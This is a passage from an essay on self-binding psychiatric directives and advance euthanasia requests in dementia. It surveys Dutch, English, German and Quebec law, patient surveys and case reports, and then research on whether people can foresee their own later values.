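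A settlement can still be worth keeping for other reasons. People who disagree about rights have to live under common rules, and they can plan better if those rules do not change after every election. But that is an argument for stability among many people, and it applies just as well to those who never accepted the original decision.

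## What do law and medicine do when the later self refuses?

A few legal systems now allow something like the contracts between psychiatrists and patients that Schelling discussed in his footnote. Someone with bipolar disorder, who has healthy periods between episodes of mania or depression, can write a *self-binding directive* consenting in advance to admission or treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. The Netherlands and Quebec let people ask in advance for a doctor to end their life once dementia has left them unable to decide. In both practices, the person may resist when the time comes. Psychiatric patients usually recover and can say whether the doctors were right to overrule their refusal, but patients with dementia will never be able to say, and a mistaken decision to end their life can't be reversed.

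### What the patient asks for

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who had been in hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including his bed. His family could recognise the start of an episode, but at that point P resisted treatment and seemed to be in control, so he usually fell below the threshold for compulsory treatment. By the time he reached it, he had already done great damage to his life. For three years, whenever he was well, he had asked doctors to detain him as soon as the next episode began, although he hated being detained and expected it to be harrowing.

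P listed the signs that should prompt an assessment, including fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Plenty of healthy people do these things, and they count as warnings only because of what has followed them in P's life. P has been manic many times and knows what he does and says, whereas Margo had to guess what dementia would be like.

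He is also likely to lose capacity during an episode. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. Patients often regain it in about a month. During an episode, patients typically lose *appreciation*, the ability to apply to themselves information they understand in the abstract. A manic patient might explain accurately how mania ruins people's finances while insisting that his own spending is an investment.

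However, the 97% were already ill enough for a hospital to admit them, and P wants doctors to step in before that. He asks for admission "even if I seem to still have some control", and at that point he may well still have capacity. Gergel and Owen would let doctors use a directive only once the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Doctors would judge this partly by the signs the patient has described. That would probably help P sooner than the ordinary rules do, but perhaps not as soon as he would like.

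### Who decides that the time has come

The Netherlands introduced legal rules for self-binding directives in 2008 and replaced them in 2020. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, summarise the current requirements. The person must be at least 16, have capacity confirmed by an independent doctor, and write the directive with the professional who treats them. The directive must describe the circumstances in which compulsory treatment should begin, the treatment, how long it may last and when it must stop. It must also name a contact person and give a period of validity, according to Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. When the circumstances seem to have arisen, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the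 case and a judge must authorise treatment. An ordinary Dutch advance directive, which people can use to refuse life-saving treatment for a physical illness, requires neither a capacity check nor a judge's approval.

These safeguards make the directives hard to use. Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation can take more than four weeks, while an episode can develop within days. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in another study called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had a Dutch directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorisation, which should have taken three days, did not arrive in time. Very few people in the Netherlands have completed a directive, and doctors rarely provide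 compulsory care based on one. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* also concludes that Dutch rules meant to increase patients' autonomy have created more bureaucracy for them. Members of van Melle's team have proposed that a trusted person and the psychiatrist apply for authorisation together, and that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

Even a quick procedure would leave room for disagreement about the trigger. One patient's directive tolerates "a bit of excitement", which the patient admits is hard to tell apart from the beginning of mania. Another described how her sister had phoned the clinic to say that things were going badly. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and found nothing wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right, and the patient wanted staff in future to act on the signs in the directive instead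 of their own impressions. (A directive cannot remove the need for judgment, but it lets the patient decide what others should be looking for.)

German law makes advance directives binding in psychiatry, as in the rest of medicine, so patients can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance. But they cannot instruct doctors to treat them by force under conditions they have chosen, because any treatment against a patient's current wishes must meet the general legal criteria for involuntary treatment. England has had no specific rules for self-binding directives either. Patients there can ask in advance to be assessed under the Mental Health Act if certain symptoms appear, but two doctors and usually a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary.

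### Acting while the patient still has capacity

Gergel and Owen report that the 2008 Dutch law allowed doctors to use a directive without finding that the patient had lost capacity. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, defend such a rule for a stage they call *spiralling*, when warning signs have appeared but the patient has not yet relapsed. They quote the story of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. After a long healthy period, she decides she no longer needs her medication and stops taking it. She becomes distrustful, begins to hear voices, and eventually lives on the streets until the police take her to an emergency room.

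Standing and Lawlor argue that competence comes in degrees. A spiralling patient may pass the usual test and still be less competent than she was when she signed her directive. Doctors could compare her competence at the two times, or require a higher level of competence from a patient who wants to overturn her own directive. Standing and Lawlor also want doctors to ask which decision fits better with what the patient finds meaningful in life.

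They add an argument from *soft paternalism*, the view that others may interfere with a choice only to make sure it is informed and voluntary. Suppose a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him by shouting. A bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does. Similarly, doctors who cannot tell whether a patient has changed her mind or is becoming ill may restrain her temporarily, and she can cancel the directive later.

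The comparison justifies a short delay more easily than a course of treatment. The man on the bridge can explain himself in a minute, but it may take weeks to learn whether a patient is relapsing, and by then doctors may have given her powerful drugs that she competently refused. The argument from degrees of competence also needs a limit, because most people decide less well on some days than on others and nobody may overrule them for it. The best limit is to apply a higher standard of competence only when the patient has asked for it. Someone who has relapsed several times and made that request for her next episode differs from someone who is merely tired.

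If Lucy chose stopping her medication as the trigger for her directive, the directive would bind her while she was still healthy. When she first stops, she has no symptoms, and her reasoning, though mistaken, is ordinary. Some people want a directive to take effect this early. A psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose directive called for immediate admission and medication. Its triggers included manic symptoms and reducing or stopping her medication. If the patient has no other signs of illness, doctors would do better to remind her of the directive and see her often than to medicate her by force.

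### What people with bipolar disorder think

In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the answers of the 565 who also gave clear reasons. Of these, 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% against. Support is higher in this group mainly because ambivalent people seldom explained their answer.

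Most supporters, 411 out of 463, said that illness distorts their thinking. Some wrote that they become a different person. One was grateful after each episode not to have died by suicide, but knew that suicidal plans would seem like true desires the next time. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as faster treatment. Being detained had not turned them against the idea, since 36% of supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents.

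About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a directive being out of date. Twenty-six believed their thinking was still valid when they were ill, and 26 feared harm to their rights or dignity. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", wrote one. Another enjoyed being manic, felt productive, and did the most damage when depressed. This person did not want treatment for mania but expected a psychiatrist to press for it. A directive covering only severe depression would suit this person, if the psychiatrist agreed to write it.

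The survey's 82% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 5.61% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers as well as patients, and most of the 565 were white British women. The question was about people who want others to respect their care plan "even if they no longer agree with it", and it did not mention force. Such a plan could also ask doctors to keep the person out of hospital. Some respondents read it that way, including an opponent who feared that a plan to stay at home would prevent a necessary admission. According to Van Melle and colleagues, a smaller share in the same survey, 69%, favoured having a self-binding clause in their own directive.

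The survey also gives little support to Standing and Lawlor. Most respondents, whether for or against, seemed to assume that others would use a directive only when the person could no longer make treatment decisions. They were confident that severe illness would make this obvious. Only 12 worried about confirming that capacity was impaired.

### Interviews and reviews

Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, interviewed six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals in Germany, and held a discussion with five researchers. Many participants saw early admission more as help than as coercion. They hoped it would protect people from debt, damaged relationships and the shame of remembering what they had done. One patient, whose colleagues had tried and failed to have him committed during a manic episode, often wished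 they had succeeded. Participants were more critical of forcing medication early. A well-drafted directive can treat admission and medication separately. For example, it can allow doctors to admit the person at the first signs but to give medication only if the person gets worse.

The participants also worried about misuse. One professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel and announcing that it was time to use it. Participants suggested that two psychiatrists, one of them independent, should assess capacity, and that two professionals and someone close to the patient should check for the warning signs. These were opinions about a hypothetical arrangement, since German law did not provide for it.

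In 2023 the same Bochum research group and its partners in London, Berlin and Amsterdam published three more papers, which Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* summarises. One was a systematic review of the arguments in 50 articles, most of them conceptual, where the most common dispute was whether directives increase or reduce a patient's autonomy. Another compared the interviews and surveys from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The third recommended safeguards, such as having a neutral person present when the patient writes the directive and meeting after each crisis to discuss whether doctors followed it.

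Scholten and colleagues found that patients, relatives and professionals rarely shared the philosophers' worries about personal identity or expired consent. They were more concerned that nobody would find a patient's directive in a crisis, that capacity would be hard to assess, or that no hospital bed would be available. The United Kingdom had 0.34 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people in 2021, compared with 1.30 in Germany. The three groups did share one theoretical concern with the philosophers, that relatives or doctors might pressure a patient who is writing a directive.

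The researchers concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks. Their evidence shows that many people interested in these directives want them. It does not show how well the directives work, because none of the interviews or surveys measured whether patients with one lost less money or spent less time in hospital. People who had decided against a directive were also less likely to take part, and an objection about consent can be sound even if few patients mention it.

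### A directive in use

In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. Jessica, a widowed mother in her fifties with bipolar disorder, was about to start a new job and did not want to lose it because of another manic episode. At the first meeting about the directive, the people helping her noticed that she was depressed and had trouble imagining recovery. She still had basic capacity, but they postponed the meeting until she was better. In the final document, dated August 2021, she wrote that she needed to be in hospital if she became "psychotically manic". Asked what professionals should do if she later contradicted it, she told them to follow the plan, because it was "me being my best friend".

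When she relapsed, she at first agreed with the document. As the mania got worse, she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed. Her objection was plausible and partly true, but the document included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity and a note in her own words that her depression had lifted, so the doctors had good reason not to believe her. They detained her under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later, when she had recovered, she said they had been right to follow her earlier wishes. She kept the self-binding clause but asked that police attend any future assessment only if necessary, because the last one had frightened her.

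Jessica's approval is stronger evidence than the mere gratitude Schelling distrusted, because she remembered the frightening assessment and chose to risk another. A real case is unlikely to come closer to Ahab agreeing to a second burning. She had also asked for the treatment beforehand, which most involuntary patients have not done.

The case is weaker evidence about whether the document made a difference. English law did not require anyone to follow it, and the doctors might have detained Jessica without it. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, but only two used the document to plan her treatment, and both had worked in a team involved in the research project. The researchers also chose her partly because she was willing to have her story published, and someone who still resented being detained might not have agreed to that.

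### The disability-rights objection and English law

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the framework these directives operate in. As Gergel and colleagues explain, it regards assessments of mental capacity as discriminatory and has called for all involuntary treatment to be abolished. On this view, a person in a manic episode has the same right to refuse treatment as anyone else. Yet the committee also insists that people with disabilities have a right to plan in advance.

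These two commitments conflict when P writes down his warning signs and then, once they appear, refuses to go to hospital. If his present refusal is always decisive, his plan is useless in the one situation he made it for. If the plan can override his refusal, someone has to explain why the earlier decision has more authority, which is hard to do without saying that P can no longer judge his own situation properly. Gergel and colleagues believe that their survey challenges the committee's position. The survey does show that the committee does not speak for every patient, but it does not justify involuntary treatment of people who never asked for it, including the respondents who rejected the idea. The committee's suspicion of psychiatric power is also a good reason to make sure that nobody has to sign a directive to receive care.

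England and Wales have chosen a cautious reform. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) reports that the new Mental Health Act became law on 18 December 2025. Section 44 introduces *advance choice documents*, in which people record their decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric admission and treatment. The health service must provide information about these documents and help people write them as it considers appropriate. It must also consider the particular benefits of writing one in the year after leaving hospital.

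An advance choice document covers only decisions the person has lost the capacity to make by the time they arise. Jessica could use one to request admission for when she is manic, but it would not give P what he wants if he still had capacity at the first signs. Section 44 does not oblige doctors to admit someone because they requested it in the document.

The section has not yet come into force. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the few provisions that took effect in February 2026, mostly concerning prisoners and conditional discharge, and gives no timetable for the rest. According to NHS Providers' *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), the reforms will take eight to ten years to phase in. Much will depend on the Code of Practice, which guides professionals in applying the Act. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026),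 a minister promised a public consultation on the Code in early 2027.

### A request to die in the Netherlands

Dutch law does not punish a doctor who ends a patient's life if the doctor meets certain conditions, which Gloeckler and colleagues list. The patient must have asked freely, after careful thought and with a proper understanding of their situation. They must also be suffering unbearably, with no hope of getting better and no other reasonable way to relieve the suffering. An independent doctor must examine the patient, and a regional committee reviews every case afterwards. A written request can legally replace a spoken one when the patient can no longer express their will.

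The leading case concerned a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She had written that she wanted euthanasia and did not want to live in a home for elderly people with dementia. In a later version, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. By the time she entered a nursing home in 2016, she no longer understood what euthanasia meant. She was often distressed and frequently said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it was too soon. Her doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When she began to get up during the procedure, her relatives held her while the doctor completed the injection.

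Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld that decision and set aside a disciplinary ruling against her. It held that doctors may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request covers the situation in which the patient can no longer express their will. If the wording is unclear, the doctor may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient meant, such as conversations with the family. The patient must still be suffering unbearably, and the doctor may need to consult a second independent colleague. Doctors must also consider whether the patient's words or behaviour suggest that the request does not fit the present situation. The court accepted that a doctor may give a sedative beforehand if the patient is likely to become agitated.

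Under the ruling, the patient's later behaviour can show that she is not suffering as she feared, or that she never meant the request to apply to her present state, but a "no" does not automatically stop the procedure. This is reasonable if she has no idea what she is refusing. The sedative is harder to defend, because it can suppress behaviour that might have made the doctor reconsider. A doctor who intends to use one should first observe the patient carefully over a long period. The wording of the request in this case was also a poor basis for ending a life, since asking to die when *I* think the time is right can easily mean that the writer wants to make the final decision herself.

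A Dutch doctor could not lawfully end Margo's life while she was contented, however clear her request, because the law requires that the patient be suffering. But a directive that only refused antibiotics would be binding without any finding that she was suffering. The arguments over her present contentment apply equally to euthanasia and refusal, because she would lose the same enjoyable life either way. Dutch law treats the two cases differently because doctors have a duty to respect a refusal but no duty to end a life.

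Doctors seldom act on such requests. Secondary accounts of the review committees' figures for 2025 differ on whether seven or eleven patients without capacity received euthanasia.

### Quebec and refusal by gesture

Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying, the Canadian term for euthanasia and assisted suicide, since 30 October 2024. The person making the request must already have been diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity, such as Alzheimer's disease. A healthy person who fears dementia, as Margo did when she signed, cannot make a request. With a doctor or specialist nurse, the person describes the symptoms that should later count as consent, such as no longer recognising their children. They can also name a trusted person to tell the medical team when these symptoms seem to have appeared.

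Even when the symptoms are present, a doctor or specialist nurse must also find that the patient appears to have enduring, unbearable suffering that cannot be relieved by tolerable means, and a second professional must agree. If the patient then refuses, in words or by a gesture, the team must not go ahead. A patient can refuse in this way without having capacity, but only someone with capacity can formally withdraw the request.

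Under this rule, the Dutch patient's attempt to get up might have saved her life. The rule protects people who have some sense of what is happening and do not want it. It can also defeat a considered request by accident, because a patient who pushes away a needle may simply dislike needles. Canada's federal criminal code addresses a similar problem for patients who lose capacity shortly before a planned death. It forbids doctors to proceed if the patient shows refusal or resistance, but does not count involuntary movements in response to touch. No definition will settle every case. When a gesture is ambiguous, wrongly stopping is safer than wrongly proceeding, because the team can try again if the patient was only startled, though the patient may suffer longer.

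Quebec had reportedly approved more than 2,100 advance requests by February 2026. That figure counts people who have arranged for a possible future death, so it does not measure how many have died this way or how often a doctor has stopped because of a patient's gesture.

Quebec's rule would make a self-binding directive pointless. Jessica wrote hers because she expected to refuse and wanted her doctors to overrule her. They could do so with some confidence because her admission was temporary, and once she recovered she could complain about it or change the document. People who request euthanasia usually do not expect to resist it, so their resistance may mean that something they did not foresee has happened. Euthanasia also cannot be undone, whereas a doctor who stops can still act later if the request proves to be right.

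| | What must be true now, besides the earlier wish | Who checks independently | Can the person revoke or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch self-binding directive | The circumstances the person described have arisen | A second psychiatrist and a judge | A refusal during the crisis does not cancel it |
| English advance choice document (not yet in force) | Loss of capacity about the matter, and legal grounds for any detention | Two doctors and usually a specialist social worker, for detention | It does not bind doctors to admit the person |
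| Dutch written request for euthanasia | Unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement | At least one independent doctor; a committee afterwards | Yes, while competent; later behaviour counts as evidence |
| Quebec advance request | The symptoms described, and unbearable suffering that nobody can tolerably relieve | A second doctor or specialist nurse | Yes, while competent; afterwards any refusal stops it, even a gesture |

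## How well do people foresee what they will later value?

A healthy woman who refuses future treatment in case she develops dementia has no earlier episodes to go by, unlike Jessica. If the woman imagines the disease wrongly, her doctors may enforce a mistake. Nobody can test her forecast by asking her later, because by then she cannot compare her life with what she expected. Researchers have instead studied whether treatment preferences last in people who can still answer, and how well healthy people predict life with an illness or disability.

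### Do treatment preferences last?

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked the same people about end-of-life care more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, which is reassuring because most living wills are refusals. But older people without a serious illness changed their minds more often than seriously ill patients did, and a healthy person writing a living will about dementia is more like the first group.

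*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the 15 best studies, the share of patients who had changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found more stability because they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart.

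The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she gives a different answer even once, so the share counted as unstable can only rise as researchers keep asking. Suppose every patient has a 15% chance of departing from her first answer each time researchers return. After one return visit 15% of patients will count as unstable, and after six visits about 62% will, although 85% would repeat their first answer on any given day. A doctor who has to act on a recorded preference needs to know how many patients would still give their first answer on the day of the decision.

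*The stability of treatment preferences among patients*, a small study of 104 people with advanced cancer, shows the same effect. A month after first choosing between life-prolonging care and comfort care, 81% made the same choice. Only 68% kept to their first choice throughout a follow-up of up to three months. The changes followed no consistent direction, so doctors could not have corrected for them by assuming that patients come to want more treatment or less.

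Murali and colleagues describe patients whose preferences shifted with depression and hopelessness. In one study, those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. These changes do not look like learning, and they suggest that a later preference can be less informed than the one it replaces. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on recorded wishes. That is good advice for a cancer patient who can still say what she wants. But the family of a patient with moderate dementia would be deciding for her, and would still need to know how much her old wishes should count.

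People are also more consistent about some preferences than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important various aims were to them. Of those who answered every time, 86% were consistent about the importance of being comfortable, but only 61% were consistent about the importance of extending life, which is the preference that directives like Margo's depend on.

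The most stable answers come from people who already have a directive. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues sent questionnaires every 18 months to 4,463 members of a Dutch right-to-die association and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association (*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, 2018). Among those who had recently experienced a change such as an illness or a death in the family, about 97% to 98% said their views on the end of life had stayed the same or become stronger.

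The people surveyed had thought about the subject and joined an organisation devoted to it, so they probably have firmer views than most. But van Wijmen and colleagues asked them whether their views had changed rather than comparing their answers about particular treatments between questionnaires, and someone whose views drift slowly may not notice. In each period, between 6% and 10% of the right-to-die members had altered their directive or written a new one, though an alteration might only clarify the wording.

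### How strictly do people want others to follow their directives?

A person who doubts her forecast of what she will value can let others override her earlier choices. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys fail, if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. The patients then said how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

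A doctor would therefore go against what many of these patients wanted by either following every directive to the letter or treating every directive as mere advice. The patients had long experience of dialysis but none of dementia, which may be why so many were willing to let someone else decide. Their answers don't show whether those who gave no leeway understood dementia better or were just more confident.

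Some modern forms address the question directly. According to *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia*, one version of the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, an American form, leaves the proxy entirely free to depart from it. By contrast, the Dutch woman whose doctor put a sedative in her coffee had signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request "about which I might have changed my mind". Wijsbek and Nys (2022), who call her Mrs. Cornel, quote the clause in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*.

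Neither kind of clause covers every case. *Flaws in advance directives* discusses patients who have crossed a boundary they set in advance, such as no longer recognising their children, but still seem serene and even smile. A form could ask what should happen in that case. Without an answer, the doctor has to guess whether the patient overlooked the possibility or thought it made no difference.

### Do people with disabilities live better than others expect?

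Healthy people often think life with a serious disability would be very bad, but many disabled people disagree. In 1999 Albrecht and Devlieger named this the *disability paradox*. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke* reports that they interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and that 54.3% of those with moderate or serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, notes that researchers have found similar gaps for cancer, stroke, brain injury and several other conditions.

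One explanation is that healthy people forecast badly. When they imagine using a wheelchair, they think about stairs and forget that they would still have friends, meals and television. Psychologists call this the *focusing illusion*. Healthy people also underestimate how much they would adapt by finding new ways to do things and taking up different goals.

Another explanation is that disabled people have lowered their standards. Someone who says her life is "7 out of 10" may mean 7 for a person in her condition. To avoid this problem, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, recorded people's moods during daily life instead of asking them to rate their lives overall. They found no evidence that dialysis patients were less happy than healthy people. Healthy people who were asked to predict the patients' moods expected them to be worse.

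The dialysis patients were wrong too. According to the British Psychological Society's summary of the study, they thought they would have been in a much better mood if they had never had kidney disease. They knew how they felt on dialysis, but seem to have misjudged how they would have felt without the disease. So when a person's earlier and later selves disagree, having lived through a change may not make the later self a reliable judge of what life would have been like without it.

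Mood is only one part of well-being, and a study can miss a difference that exists. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites evidence that becoming disabled can cause a lasting drop in well-being and that some people keep declining for years. A woman who expects a disability to make her miserable is probably too pessimistic, but she could be right.

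### Have their lives improved, or have their standards changed?

Researchers who study changing standards call them *response shift*. The term goes back to 1979, when Howard and colleagues evaluated training meant to make people less dogmatic. As *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts, participants rated themselves as *more* dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the training had helped. Howard proposed that they now had a stricter idea of what counted as dogmatic. He suggested asking people after such a programme to rate their earlier selves again, so that both ratings would use the same standard.

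Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, distinguish three forms of response shift. In *recalibration*, a person uses the scale differently. She calls her tiredness severe before chemotherapy, but after the exhaustion of treatment she would call the same tiredness mild. In *reprioritization*, she changes how much different parts of her life matter to her, perhaps caring less about her career and more about her family. In *reconceptualization*, she changes her idea of what a good quality of life includes.

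Of the 150 studies that Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed, 130 detected response shift, but only 16.3% of the studies' 4,868 tests were positive. The studies averaged about 32 tests each, and 32 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have roughly an 80% chance of producing at least one positive result by luck alone. Still, 16.3% is about three times the rate expected from luck, so some of the shifts are probably real. Most were small. The median size was usually between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations for recalibration and rarely exceeded 0.15 for the other two forms.

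Shifts of this size could explain only part of a large gap between patients and outsiders. Graham also cites research suggesting that recalibration cannot be the main explanation. *Misimagining the unimaginable*, a 2005 review of the disability paradox, concludes that patients misreport their well-being and healthy people mispredict it.

The phrase "lowered standards" also covers two different changes. If a patient has only recalibrated how she uses the scale, her rating is misleading, because she feels worse than someone else would infer from the number. If her priorities have changed, the rating may be accurate. For example, a violinist who loses the use of a hand may come to care more about teaching than performing. She may be right that her life is going well by her new values, even if her earlier self was right that it would go badly by the old ones. Measuring her happiness more accurately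 would not settle which values to use.

*A Matter of Taste*, a study of people with ALS who use feeding tubes, questions whether such patients judge their quality of life by comparison. They described the good things they still experienced and treated their disabilities as facts of life, without weighing them against what they used to be able to do. If so, an outsider who focuses on the loss, as a healthy person writing a directive usually does, is answering a different question from a patient who rates the life that remains.

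### The end of history illusion

Someone could predict her future circumstances correctly and still be wrong about what she will care about. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied this with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described their current personality, values or tastes and those they had ten years earlier. Others described their current ones and those they expected to have in ten years. The researchers compared, for instance, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. They seemed to think that they had changed until recently but would stay much the same from then on.

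In another experiment, participants said how much they would pay to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, or to see a present-day concert by the band that was their favourite ten years earlier. On average, they would pay $129 for the future concert and $80 for the present one.

People may report more change in their past than they predict for their future partly because they exaggerate how much they have already changed. Quoidbach and colleagues compared their personality results with an American study that had tested the same people about ten years apart, and concluded that mistaken predictions explained at least part of the gap. But this comparison could overstate the mistake, because anyone who fills in a questionnaire twice, years apart, will answer slightly differently by chance, which looks like change, while a person who describes her present and future selves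 in one sitting can simply repeat her answers.

A more serious problem is that people may expect to change without knowing how. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to become more religious or less. If she has to give a single figure for how religious she will be in ten years, her best guess is the figure she would give today. The researchers would record that she predicted no change, although she was sure she would change. To avoid this, they would need to ask how much she expects to change in either direction.

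This objection mostly doesn't apply to the concert experiment, since people who think their tastes may change in any direction should pay less for a distant ticket to see today's favourite. But the prices people name for imaginary concerts are weak evidence about deep convictions. The illusion is probably real, though it may be smaller than the questionnaires suggest. It gives people a good reason to reread a directive every few years while they can still change it.

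### Can anyone evaluate an experience before having it?

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks the difficulty goes deeper than bias. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that people normally make big decisions by imagining what each option would be like for them and choosing the one that seems best. This method fails when an experience is *epistemically transformative*, meaning that a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting a new fruit. Some experiences are also *personally transformative*, because they change what the person cares about most. Paul's main example is having a child. A woman who does not want children cannot know what it would be like to love her own child, and having one might change her preferences so much that she would be glad she had.

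Paul also imagines someone with the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they tell her it is wonderful but that no human could understand why. She cannot tell whether they have discovered something valuable or just acquired a vampire's tastes.

Wijsbek and Nys describe how Emily Walsh applies this argument to dementia. A woman who would now hate to spend her days watching *Teletubbies*, a television programme for toddlers, may enjoy it once she has the disease. Walsh argues that if the woman writes a directive because she expects to be wretched, she runs a significant risk of making a mistake.

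Wijsbek and Nys reply that people can learn a great deal from others. Someone thinking about parenthood can talk to parents, watch them with their children and allow for differences in temperament. To learn about dementia, people can talk to relatives with a mild form, observe those who can no longer explain how they feel, and read novels about the disease. Mrs. Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. Mrs. Cornel expected to suffer as her mother had, and everyone involved in her care later agreed that her suffering was unbearable.

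One accurate forecast does not show that such forecasts are generally reliable, and Mrs. Cornel might have turned out more like Margo. But the reply weakens part of Paul's argument. A person does not need to imagine what dialysis feels like to learn that dialysis patients are often in a better mood than she would have guessed, and she can use that information as she would use a doctor's estimate of her chances of survival. Paul can object that she cannot learn from other people's reports how *she* would respond, but the same is true of most medical evidence, and patients still make reasonable decisions with it.

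Testimony is scarcest for the conditions that people fear most. Those who can describe life with dementia are mostly in its earlier stages. Occasionally, a patient thought to be unaware turns out to be able to communicate. Graham describes a man whom doctors had presumed for 12 years to be in a vegetative state. He answered questions by imagining different tasks while a scanner recorded his brain activity, and indicated that he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey. For most patients with severe dementia, others can only infer their feelings from their behaviour.

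Testimony also does not resolve the second half of Paul's argument. Friends who have become vampires may be truthful about how much they enjoy their new lives, but someone deciding whether to join them still has to choose between her present values and the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that in such cases people should ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be. That question is reasonable for a prospective parent but strange to ask about dementia, which gradually destroys the ability to understand what one has discovered.

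### Wishes that do not depend on a forecast

Some people who write directives are not predicting that they will be unhappy. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote, writes that "the prospect of being happy with the Teletubbies would not detract from the horror", and for him it would be the worst part. Learning that many people with dementia are content would give him no reason to change his directive, because he objects to becoming someone who could be content with so little. His objection is a clear example of what Dworkin calls a critical interest.

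Wijsbek and Nys go further and argue that response shift is no objection to dementia directives. Like Franklin-Hall, they think a patient who can no longer assess her old values has not revised them, whereas a man who starts using a wheelchair can reassess his life and change his view of it.

But a patient who never revoked her directive may still have been badly informed when she signed it. If she refused antibiotics solely because she expected to be frightened and in pain, and she is neither, her directive rested on a false prediction, whether or not she can now recognise the mistake. Doctors who treated her would be serving her own purpose, but this would not be true if they treated den Hartogh.

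Many directives probably rest on both kinds of reason. A woman who calls dependence degrading may hold a principle about how a person should live, or may be picturing neglect and humiliation that good carers would prevent. She may not know which, especially if nobody has asked. Whoever helps her write the directive could describe a patient like Margo and ask whether she would still want doctors to withhold treatment if she were in that condition.

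If she says yes, contentment alone will not show that she made a mistake. But her answer is still partly a guess about herself. Many people are sure they could never accept life in a wheelchair, and some say this is a matter of dignity, not happiness. When it happens, they often find that they mind much less than they expected and that dignity does not require what they thought it did. A person who is still competent can then change her instructions. Someone who would have changed her mind about dementia in the same way may lose the ability to do so before she gets the chance.

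## When does a later judgment deserve more trust than an earlier one?

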